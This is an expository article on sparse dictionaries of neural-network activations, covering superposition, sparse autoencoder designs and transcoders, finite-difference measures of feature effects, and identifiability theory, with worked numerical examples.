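# Sparse dictionaries of neural activations and finite-difference measures of what their features do

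## Activations, candidate features and the meaning of a finite difference

A sparse dictionary of neural activations is a large set of learned directions. Adding a few of them together in the right amounts approximately rebuilds a neural network's internal state at one point in its computation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, build these dictionaries because the raw state is a long list of numbers that mean little individually. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network trained to rebuild the state from few active units. Each direction it learns is only a candidate feature, something the network itself may use. To find out what a candidate does, researchers change the state along that direction, run the rest of the network and compare the outputs, or they estimate the difference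 in outputs from slopes. These measures have no established collective name, but "finite-difference measures" describes them, after the term in numerical analysis for the difference between a function's values at two points.

### From text to logits

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of n numbers, its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from other token positions. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) part works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries of the vector between the two matrices are the MLP's neurons. The original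 transformer used the nonlinear function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

Neither part overwrites the vector; each adds its output to it. If a_k and m_k are the outputs of the attention and MLP parts of layer k, and h_0 is the embedding, then after layer ℓ the vector is

h_ℓ = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ).

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets the layers pass information to one another. An activation is the vector of numbers the network holds at one layer and one token position. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix multiplies the final activation to produce one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into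 probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies that token's odds by e, about 2.7.

In the sum above, each layer adds its output to the residual stream, but the effect of adding a vector to the stream is not itself additive. If a researcher adds a vector after layer 10 of a 50-layer model, the vector stays in the sum, but it also alters the inputs to layers 11 to 50, which compute their outputs through nonlinear functions. Each layer also normalises the residual stream, rescaling it before use, and the formula omits this step. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) justify the omission in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, by noting that for a fixed input the rescaling is close to multiplication by a constant. Changing the activation also changes that constant.

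### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Some individual neurons have a clear meaning. For example, early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 contain neurons that detect curves. Neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in language models, where many neurons respond strongly to several things with no evident connection. This is called polysemanticity. Barez and colleagues define a neuron as polysemantic if inputs involving two distinct concepts both drive it to large values, and if intervening on those values changes the behaviour associated with both.

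We have even less reason to expect individual coordinates of the residual stream to be meaningful. If we rotate the whole space, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model behaves exactly as before, although the coordinates have different values. Elhage and colleagues call this having no privileged basis. MLP activations do have one, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. This is a reason to expect some alignment between neurons and meanings, but it doesn't guarantee it.

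The leading explanation of polysemanticity is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. For now, a feature means a property that the network represents and uses. The architecture creates pressure to store many features. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream has therefore received output from 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions.

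A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones, whose cosines with each other stay below some small bound, can grow exponentially with n. This makes the hypothesis geometrically possible, but features whose directions are not exactly perpendicular interfere with each other. Suppose features 1 and 2 have unit-length directions d_1 and d_2, and the activation is z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2. A later layer that measures feature 1 by projecting the activation onto d_1 obtains z_1 plus a noise term, z_2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions.

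Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training can produce this trade-off. They trained small ReLU networks to compress five synthetic features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

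The pentagon shows why sparsity matters. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and the others are 144° apart, with a cosine of −0.81. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, projecting onto the five directions gives 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a threshold of 0.31 removes the rest of the noise. If features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, their sum is a vector of length 0.62 along direction 2, which lies between them, so the activation is identical to that of feature 2 alone at strength 0.62. If each feature is present a tenth of the time, independently of the others, a given pair occurs together in one case out of a hundred, which is rare enough for a network to tolerate the error.

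It is uncertain how far this carries over to language models, and the toy-model paper calls it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of superposition, since they have other possible causes. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists three: perpendicular features that don't line up with the neurons, features with a nonlinear form, and representations composed of parts without discrete features at all. In the first case, if two perpendicular features lie at 45° to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, though nothing is in superposition. Barez and colleagues add that Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found polysemanticity in cases with no more features than neurons, and that dictionary methods can return interpretable directions where there is no superposition. So finding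 such directions does not confirm the superposition hypothesis.

### The sparse sum

Superposition suggests a specific form for an activation:

h ≈ b + Σ z_i d_i, with few of the z_i different from zero.

Here b is a fixed offset, the d_i are directions from a list of m entries, with m larger than n, and z_i is the amount of direction i in this activation. The list is the same for all inputs, but the amounts vary. The reconstruction error is the part of h that the sum does not reproduce, and L0 is the average number of nonzero amounts per activation.

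With more directions than dimensions, the equation normally has infinitely many solutions, so choosing among them requires a further condition. Here, the condition is that few of the amounts are nonzero. Results from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, show that if the true amounts are sparse enough, one can often recover them from the shorter vector. Recovery fails in the pentagon example, where a method that prefers the fewest active directions will return direction 2 alone when given the sum of directions 1 and 3.

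Linearity is also an assumption. Elhage and colleagues apply it only to the step from features to activation, which they treat as a weighted sum. The features themselves, they say, are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input text. They expect features to be stored linearly because a neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step. Older evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus that for "man" plus that for "woman" lands near "queen". Barez and colleagues separate a strong version of the claim, that linear directions are the best representation of every concept, from a weak version that covers only some concepts. They cite probes and interventions along single directions in support of the weak version. Algorithmic representations that depend on nonlinear transformations and features spread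 over several interacting subspaces are evidence against the strong one. They conclude that linearity is a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems right. A dictionary of single directions may therefore split a curved or many-dimensional feature into pieces.

### Where sparse coding came from

The sparse sum predates the networks that researchers now apply it to. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that sensory neurons represent the world accurately with as few of them active at a time as possible. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, turned this idea into a learning procedure for natural images. They modelled each image as a weighted sum of small patterns, I(x, y) = Σ w_b(x, y) h_b. The procedure learns one set of patterns w_b for all images and a sparse set of weights h_b for each image.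 *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* explains that "sparse" here meant that the weights took very small or very large values more often than a Gaussian variable would. Many current methods are stricter and set most weights to exactly zero.

The patterns that emerged were localised, oriented and selective for structure at a particular scale, much like the receptive fields of simple cells in the mammalian primary visual cortex. A cell's receptive field is the patch of the image it responds to. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), by the same two researchers, examined the case where there are more patterns than the input has effective dimensions, so the patterns must overlap. Superposition has the same geometry, but in activations instead of images.

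Interpretability researchers had two reasons to borrow sparse coding. An activation is a vector, as an image is, and according to the superposition hypothesis it is a sparse sum over an unknown overcomplete list, which is the kind of list sparse coding is designed to find. But classical procedures require a lot of computation, because they solve a separate search problem to find the amounts for every new vector. An SAE replaces that search with a learned function that computes the amounts in one pass. Olshausen and Field could compare their patterns with independent measurements of real cells, but nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare a dictionary with.

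### Features and latents

Because that list is missing, it helps to have separate words for what the network represents and what the dictionary contains. A *feature* is a property the network represents and uses. A *latent* is one learned unit of a dictionary, and its *decoder direction* is the vector d_i that it adds to the reconstruction when active. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both, which makes it sound as though training a dictionary were the same as discovering the network's features.

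There is no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it counts "cat plus car" as a feature just as much as "cat". The second, any property that humans understand, is too narrow because a protein-folding model might rely on a chemical structure that chemists have no concept for yet. Elhage and colleagues lean towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but admit that it is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues instead define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept's presence and matters causally to it. The causal condition is the harder one for a latent to meet, because a latent can faithfully track a regularity in the text while the later layers make no use of it.

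The match can fail in other ways too. One latent may blend two features that usually occur together, or several latents may each capture part of one feature. A feature that is rare in the training text may have no latent. Even when a latent passes a causal test, other structures in the model may also represent its concept. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal in chat models, where a single known direction can push a model towards or away from refusing a request, but other structures not yet identified may also represent refusal.

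### Finite differences

Testing a latent causally means changing an activation and looking at what follows. Let F be the rest of the network from one layer onward, with the text and the activations at other positions of that layer held fixed, and let its output be a single number, such as the logit of one token. For an activation h and a change Δ, the finite-difference effect is

F(h + Δ) − F(h).

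Setting Δ = −z_i d_i removes latent i (ablation), and setting Δ = α d_i adds a chosen amount α of the latent's direction (steering). Up to rounding, the resulting finite difference is an exact fact about the network for that particular Δ, h and F.

To compare changes of different sizes, one divides by the size. For a step ε along a direction d there are two standard quotients:

forward: [F(h + εd) − F(h)] / ε

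central: [F(h + εd) − F(h − εd)] / 2ε

Where F is smooth, both approach the derivative of F along d as ε shrinks to zero. Gradient-based estimates use this derivative. When the output is a vector, the slopes of all its entries form a matrix called the Jacobian, which the Jacobian lens uses to build its readout in words.

For steps of ordinary size the quotients depend on the step. Take F to vary along d as t², starting from t = 1, where the derivative is 2:

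ε = 1: (2² − 1²) / 1 = 3

ε = 0.1: (1.1² − 1²) / 0.1 = 2.1

The central quotient gives 2 for both steps because the errors on the two sides cancel for a parabola. They do not cancel in general, and networks contain many thresholds, near which the derivative can be 0 even though a larger step changes the output. Suppose F varies as max(0, t − 1), starting from t = 0. The derivative is 0, and so is the forward quotient for every step up to 1, but a step of 4 gives 3/4. Both calculations are correct, yet someone who measures only the slope will conclude that the direction has no effect, while the large step shows one. However, a large step may make h + Δ an activation that no real text would produce.

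The choice of output matters in the same way. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens whose logits differ by x, and a change raises x by 2. If x starts at 0, the probability of the favoured token rises from 50% to 88%. If x starts at 4, it rises from 98.2% to 99.8%. The effect on the logits is the same in both cases, but the effect on the probability is more than twenty times smaller in the second.

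Finite differences can be computed for any direction d, not only one from a dictionary. Even a random direction will seldom have an effect of exactly zero, so an effect alone does not show that a latent is a feature. A latent that matches a feature perfectly can also appear to have no effect if the step is too small or if the feature does not influence the chosen output. We therefore need to test separately whether a sparse dictionary finds what the network uses and whether the measure of effect correctly reflects that use.

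## How a sparse dictionary is trained on activations

To train an SAE, researchers run a large body of text through a frozen language model and record the activation at a chosen layer for each token position. Nobody labels the text or specifies which features to look for. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, recorded the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, because a layer near the end should contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token. They subtracted from each activation the mean of its entries, rescaled the result to length 1, and trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens. Smaller studies have used much less text. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, used a billion tokens of web text, in batches of 4,096.

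### Encoder, decoder and loss

Later papers take as their baseline the design that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). Its encoder gives each latent i a number, the pre-activation p_i, by projecting the activation onto an encoder direction e_i and adding a bias c_i. A ReLU then turns the pre-activations into the amounts z_i. The decoder adds up the decoder directions in these amounts to give the reconstruction ĥ:

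p_i = e_i · (h − b) + c_i

z_i = max(0, p_i)

ĥ = b + Σ z_i d_i

Gradient descent adjusts all the e_i, c_i and d_i, and the offset b, to lower the average over many activations of

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_i.

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the amounts multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher sets. The L1 penalty stands in for L0, the number of active latents, which the researcher actually wants to keep low. Gradient descent can't minimize L0 directly because a tiny change to the weights nearly always leaves the count unchanged, so its slope is zero.

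Here is a decomposition small enough to do by hand. Take a two-dimensional activation h = (1.4, 1.45), an offset of zero, and three decoder directions of length 1:

d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (0, 1), d_3 = (0.6, 0.8).

Let the encoder directions equal the decoder directions, with biases of −1.5, −1.5 and 0. The pre-activations are

p_1 = 1.4 − 1.5 = −0.1

p_2 = 1.45 − 1.5 = −0.05

p_3 = 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 1.45 = 2.

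After the ReLU, only latent 3 is active, with amount 2. The reconstruction is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and the error is (0.2, −0.15). Its squared length is 0.0625, about 1.5% of the squared length of h.

Other weights would give other decompositions of the same activation, and two of them have no error at all:

| Active latents | Amounts | Squared error | Sum of amounts | Loss at λ = 0.1 | Loss at λ = 1 |
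| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 0.0625 | 2 | 0.2625 | 2.0625 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.3125 and 1.8125 | 0 | 2.125 | 0.2125 | 2.125 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.4 and 1.45 | 0 | 2.85 | 0.285 | 2.85 |

With λ = 0.1, the one with the lowest loss of the three options uses latents 1 and 3. With λ = 1, it uses latent 3 alone and leaves the rest as error. Whether a small component along d_1 counts as a latent or as noise therefore depends on λ, which the researcher picks. The correct classification depends on what the network stored, which the loss does not measure.

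### Shrinkage, unit length and dead latents

The L1 penalty grows with the size of the amounts as well as with their number. If only latent 3 is active, the loss in the example is 0.0625 + (2 − z_3)² + λz_3, which is lowest at z_3 = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 1 the best amount is therefore 1.5, where the squared error is 0.3125, compared with 0.0625 at z_3 = 2. This underestimation is called shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a single-latent SAE that, with λ = 1, rebuilds an activation of 1 as 1/2. In both cases the amount is too low by λ/2 whatever its true value, so weakly active latents shrink by the largest proportion. Scaling the amounts back up after training only partly fixes this, because the penalty can also distort the directions that the SAE learns. Shrinkage also affects ablation, because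 subtracting z_i d_i removes only part of the feature if z_i is too small.

The penalty can also be lowered without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents. If we double the length of d_3 to (1.2, 1.6) and halve z_3 to 1, the penalty halves, and we could repeat this indefinitely. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by holding every decoder direction at length 1. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for the model Llama-3.1-8B, resets the lengths after each small batch of training data. Another solution is to multiply each amount in the penalty by the length of its direction, giving Σ z_i ‖d_i‖, which stays the same when we double d_i and halve z_i. Unit length also makes finite differences easier to interpret, because ablating a latent then moves the activation by a distance of z_i.

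Some latents stop firing during training and never recover. A latent whose pre-activation is negative on every input contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights is zero and gradient descent doesn't change them. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without preventive measures. They also cite an SAE by Templeton and colleagues (2024) in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. Early SAEs periodically gave dead latents new weights, a method called resampling. Gao and colleagues instead initialized each encoder direction to match its decoder direction and added an auxiliary loss. For each activation, this loss trains the dead latents with the highest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct the error left by the live latents. In their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, only 7% were dead.

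The percentage of dead latents depends on how a paper defines "dead". Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't activated for 10 million tokens, but other papers use 500,000 tokens or as few as five batches. A rare feature could easily be counted as dead under the shorter limits.

### Replacing the L1 penalty

Rajamanoharan and colleagues start from the observation that the encoder does two things at once. It detects which latents are active and it estimates their amounts, and the L1 penalty is useful only for detection. Their Gated SAE computes the two separately:

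g_i = e_i · (h − b) + c_i

z_i = max(0, r_i e_i · (h − b) + c′_i) if g_i > 0, otherwise 0

Here r_i is a learned positive scale and c′_i is a second bias. The penalty applies to the positive part of the gate value g_i, not to z_i. Switching a latent on or off provides no useful gradient, so another loss term trains the positive gate values to reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as the baseline for comparable fidelity. Each training step takes 50% more computation, so the baseline SAEs had 50% more latents to compensate.

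TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues adapted from earlier work on autoencoders, drop the penalty altogether:

z_i = p_i if p_i is among the k largest pre-activations, otherwise 0

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researcher now sets L0 directly, as k, and nothing in the loss pulls the amounts towards zero. With k = 1, latent 3 in the worked example keeps its full amount of 2. The drawback is that every activation gets k latents, regardless of how much it contains.

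BatchTopK relaxes TopK's limit of k latents per activation. For a batch of B activations, it keeps the B × k largest pre-activations in the whole batch, so activations use k latents on average. In tests by Bussmann and colleagues, some activations used a single latent and others more than 80. Those with very few came mostly from the marker at the start of a text, before the model has processed any of the text itself. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch selection so that an activation's latents don't depend on the other activations in its batch. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. The comparisons also measured the effect on the model's predictions, but not whether people could interpret the latents.

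Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent its own learned threshold θ_i:

z_i = p_i if p_i > θ_i, otherwise 0

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

This is called a JumpReLU SAE. Its advantage over a ReLU is that it can remove small activations without shrinking larger ones. If all three biases in the worked example are zero, the pre-activations are 1.4, 1.45 and 2, and a ReLU lets all of them through. A bias of −1.5 on every latent sets the first two to zero but also reduces the third to 0.5, whereas a threshold of 1.5 sets the first two to zero and leaves the third at 2.

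The loss here contains L0 itself, which has no slope for any single activation. Its average over many activations does have a slope, because raising θ_i slightly switches off the latent on those activations whose pre-activation was just above the old threshold. The training procedure estimates this slope from the pre-activations that fall in a narrow window around θ_i. With a rectangular window of width ε, the estimate for the L0 term is exactly a central difference quotient, the average L0 at θ_i + ε/2 minus the average L0 at θ_i − ε/2, all divided by ε. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow, because few activations fall in it, and biased if the window is too wide.

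On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs with about 131,000 latents reconstructed activations more faithfully than Gated SAEs at equal sparsity, and at least as well as TopK SAEs. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs both had more latents that fired on over a tenth of all tokens than Gated SAEs did. These latents tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary. To get a desired L0 with a JumpReLU SAE, the researcher has to find the right value of λ by trial. BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU SAEs on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. They also preserved the model's predictions better on GPT-2 small, but on Gemma 2 2B they did so only at the lowest L0 tested, 16.

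All these designs change how an SAE selects its active latents and leave the list of directions flat. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the reconstruction target. They choose several dictionary sizes m_1 < m_2 < … < m and require the first m_1 latents to rebuild the activation alone, then the first m_2, and so on up to the full dictionary:

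loss = Σ_j ‖h − b − Σ_{i ≤ m_j} z_i d_i‖² + the auxiliary loss for dead latents

In a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, the first few latents must reconstruct the activations tolerably well on their own, which favours general properties such as "punctuation mark" over narrow ones such as "comma". This is meant to counter absorption, in which a specialised latent activates instead of a general one on some of the inputs the general one should cover. Reconstruction with the full dictionary is slightly worse as a result. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ranks the design at or near the top on several benchmarks, but notes that separate training runs are not guaranteed to learn the same useful latents.

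### From one layer to GPT-4

Researchers applied sparse coding to transformers before they applied SAEs. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun and colleagues (2021) modelled activations as sparse sums of "transformer factors" and learned one dictionary for the outputs of several layers. They used non-negative sparse coding, which optimises the dictionary iteratively, and studied each factor by looking at the inputs that activated it most.

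Researchers moved to autoencoders in the autumn of 2023. In September, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues released *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which presented sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as a way around polysemantic neurons. In October, Bricken and colleagues published *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study of a one-layer transformer. According to Anthropic's summary, they extracted more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons.

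Within a year, the dictionaries were thousands of times larger. Templeton and colleagues extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and colleagues extended it to GPT-4. Gao and colleagues also found that, at a fixed k, larger language models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error. On GPT-2 small, the number of training tokens needed for convergence rose roughly as the 0.6th power of the number of latents, so doubling the dictionary size required about 1.5 times as many tokens.

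They also warn against reading too much into a falling reconstruction error. An infinitely large dictionary with k = 1 could contain a separate direction for every possible activation, which would give perfect reconstruction and perfect sparsity but reveal nothing about the network.

Training large dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so several groups have published theirs. Gao and colleagues released a suite for GPT-2 small, *Llama Scope* covers Llama-3.1-8B with TopK SAEs, and Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope for the Gemma 2 models in August 2024. Designs from 2024 were still in use in 2026, although the two examples here can't show which is most common. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning, uses TopK to avoid shrinkage, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains every SAE with BatchTopK and switches to a threshold afterwards.

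### Transcoders

An SAE at one layer gives candidate features at that layer without showing how the network computes them. One could train SAEs before and after an MLP and ask how the latents on one side produce those on the other, but the path between them runs through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoid this by replacing the MLP. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it reads the MLP's input x and learns to predict the MLP's output. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), which applies the method to models of cells, writes the loss as

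loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ Σ z_i,

where ŷ is the transcoder's output. The transcoder is in effect a second MLP with a much wider hidden layer, of which only a few units are active at a time.

The gain is a simple rule for connections between layers. When latent i of one transcoder is active, it adds z_i d_i to the residual stream. Latent j of a later transcoder reads the stream along its encoder direction e_j. The direct contribution of i to the pre-activation of j is therefore

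z_i (d_i · e_j),

if we ignore normalisation. The amount z_i varies with the text, but d_i · e_j depends only on learned weights, so a researcher can compute it once and see which latents could influence which before running any text. Attribution graphs build on such products. The rule covers only the direct path through the residual stream, though, and latent i may also influence latent j by way of the attention and MLP parts in between.

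Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on language models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and found them at least on par with SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. An SAE latent describes part of the network's state, whereas a transcoder latent describes part of what one MLP adds to that state. Ablating a transcoder latent changes the MLP's output but not its input. Because an explanation built from transcoders describes the replacement, it applies to the original MLP only as far as ŷ matches the real output.

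### Training with information about the output

The squared error depends only on the length of the error vector, but the error's effect on the rest of the network also depends on its direction. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, added random vectors to activations in GPT-2 and found only a weak correlation between the vector's length and the change in the model's prediction loss. The effect could vary by up to three orders of magnitude with the vector's direction. A dictionary with a limited number of latents may therefore use them to represent large components that hardly affect the output, and leave small but influential components in the error.

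Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, took the most direct way out and removed the reconstruction term. They insert the SAE's output into the frozen model in place of the original activation, run the remaining layers, and compare the resulting probabilities for the next token with the original ones. The loss is

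loss = KL(altered probabilities, original probabilities) + φ Σ z_i,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are equal, and φ plays the part of λ. This leaves open the possibility that the inserted vector produces the right output by a different route through the later layers. A variant therefore adds the squared error between altered and original activations at every later layer.

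On layer 6 of GPT-2 small, they compared three SAEs that do similar damage to the model's predictions. The last column is the increase in the model's prediction loss when the SAE's output replaces the activation:

| What the SAE is trained to match | L0 | Latents alive | Loss increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

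The standard SAE used more than twice as many active latents as the end-to-end one to get the same result, so much of what it encodes makes little difference to the predictions. But the purely end-to-end SAE had much larger errors at all later layers, which suggests that the worry about a different route is justified. Its latents were also not robust to a change of random seed. Training the SAE to match the later activations as well brought the errors in the final layers close to those of the standard SAE. That variant looks like the better compromise, although either end-to-end kind takes 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as the standard SAE.

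Olmo and colleagues kept the reconstruction loss and changed the selection of latents. Their Gradient SAE is a TopK SAE that ranks latents by

p_i + β p_i |d_i · ∇L|,

where ∇L is the gradient of the language model's prediction loss with respect to the activation and β is a constant. The second term is a first-order attribution. It estimates how much the prediction loss would change if one removed latent i. A latent that wins a place keeps the ordinary amount p_i, and the SAE still learns to rebuild the activation, but it must do so with directions to which the output is sensitive.

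The experiments used layer 7 of GPT-2 small. Reconstruction was comparable to TopK, with slightly less damage to the model's predictions. At an L0 of 32, 34% of latents were dead, against 43% for TopK and 29% for end-to-end SAEs. The largest difference was in steering. Olmo and colleagues multiplied each decoder direction by the unembedding matrix to find the tokens it promotes, then steered along that direction. The average gain in probability for those tokens was more than five times that of TopK latents, mostly because fewer latents had no effect.

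This is good evidence that the method finds directions with strong effects, but weaker evidence that those directions match features, because training selected them for their estimated effect. Another drawback of the ranking formula is that it depends on the prediction loss, which depends on the token that actually comes next. The set of active latents therefore depends partly on information that the activation does not contain.

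Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted the computation between latents to be sparse as well. They train one TopK SAE on the input of an MLP and another on its output, and consider the function that leads from the first set of latents to the second: decode, apply the MLP, encode again. The Jacobian J of this function contains the slope of every output latent with respect to every input latent. Their loss adds an L1 penalty on these slopes to the two reconstruction errors:

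loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ |J_ij|

Here x and y are the MLP's input and output, and x̂ and ŷ are their reconstructions. With 32,000 latents on each side, the full Jacobians for a batch of 1,000 tokens would have about a trillion entries. Only k latents are active on each side for each token, so k² entries per token are enough, or 1,024 when k = 32. This way, a pair of Jacobian SAEs took 72 minutes to train on a small model, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE.

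On Pythia-410m, a language model with 410 million parameters, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large slopes. Reconstruction was only slightly worse, and interpretability scores were similar. As a control, Farnik and colleagues repeated the procedure on a model with random weights. Its slopes were much less sparse, and the penalty improved them less, so the method seems to detect structure that Pythia-410m learned in training.

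Farnik and colleagues also used a finite difference to check whether these slopes predict the effect of larger changes. They subtracted 1 from an input latent, whose typical value was 2.5, and compared the change in an output latent with the Jacobian entry. The two had nearly the same size in 97.7% of 10 million pairs. This is encouraging for gradient estimates, but the test covered a single MLP, not all the layers that follow. The penalty also makes the function more linear than it is between ordinary SAEs. Most slopes are close to zero after such training, so both numbers are probably negligible in many of the matching pairs.

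### The effect of readout scaling

The coordinates chosen for the activations before training also determine how much each error counts. Rotating the coordinates leaves the squared error unchanged, but stretching one axis by a factor of 100 multiplies the squared error along that axis by 10,000, even though the stretched activations contain the same information. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, studied such stretching near a network's readout, which in a language model is the unembedding matrix. Any such matrix is equivalent to a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation. Their method keeps the rotations and removes the stretch, and they compare SAEs trained on the result with SAEs trained on the logits.

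They started with synthetic data made from known sparse directions and scored each SAE by the average cosine between the learned and true directions. When the largest stretch was 100 times the smallest, training on the logits scored 0.506, and removing the stretch raised this to 0.913. The result reversed in a further experiment, where they made the data sparse in the stretched coordinates. Training on the logits then scored 0.836, and removing the stretch lowered this to 0.482. Recovery was best when they trained the SAE in the coordinates where the data were built to be sparse.

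Adjusting only the loss does not solve the problem. In a separate comparison at the same stretch, ordinary training on the logits scored 0.484, and correcting the error term for the stretch raised the score to 0.628. Also removing the stretch from the encoder's input raised it to 0.818.

Nobody knows the right coordinates for a real language model, so Xiao and Wilson could only measure reconstruction. They tested three models with between 360 and 600 million parameters, in 18 combinations of model, text and sparsity. Removing the stretch gave better reconstruction of the unstretched activations in all 18, and training on the logits gave better reconstruction of the logits in 17. Each SAE was therefore better at reconstructing what it was trained to reconstruct. Stopping training early can account for part of such a gap. With a small readout for six labels, extending training from 60 to 1,000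 epochs reduced the advantage of removing the stretch from 0.0198 to 0.0016 in explained variance. But that readout had little stretch to remove, with a ratio of 1.4 between largest and smallest, so the result is weak evidence about readouts like those of the three full models, which have ratios of 14 to 79.

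## Theory and tests on data with known features

An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still learn the wrong directions. Researchers have no list of a language model's features, so they can check whether the directions are right only in a proof, which assumes such a list, or in a synthetic experiment, where they choose the features and generate the activations from them.

### When there is only one sparse decomposition

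Suppose we know the dictionary and only want the amounts. If two different sets of amounts, each with at most k nonzero entries, produce the same activation, then their difference is a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. If no such combination exists, the decomposition is unique. In the pentagon example, where five feature directions share a plane, any three directions have a combination that adds up to zero, so the decomposition is unique only for k = 1.

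Checking every combination in a large dictionary would take far too long, so classical results use simpler conditions. One relies on the coherence μ, the largest cosine between any two directions, ignoring its sign. The decomposition is unique if

k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2.

The pentagon has μ = 0.81, so k must be below 1.12, which again leaves k = 1. The restricted isometry property (RIP) also deals with imperfect reconstruction. It requires that for every set of amounts with at most k nonzero entries,

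(1 − δ) Σ z_i² ≤ ‖Σ z_i d_i‖² ≤ (1 + δ) Σ z_i²

for some small δ, so any k directions behave almost as if they were perpendicular. If this holds for 2k entries as well, two clearly different decompositions with k entries each cannot even come close to the same activation. Random directions satisfy the RIP with high probability if the number of dimensions n is at least some multiple of k log(m/k), where m is the number of directions. Because of the logarithm, m can be much larger than n.

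Learning the directions as well as the amounts requires varied data. If two features always appeared together in the same proportion, no method could distinguish them from a single feature that points along their sum. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features are identifiable under conditions that include a limit on the number of features in each activation, nearly perpendicular directions, and at least as many activations as features. It also proves that when the number of features is unknown, the smallest set that fits is identifiable.

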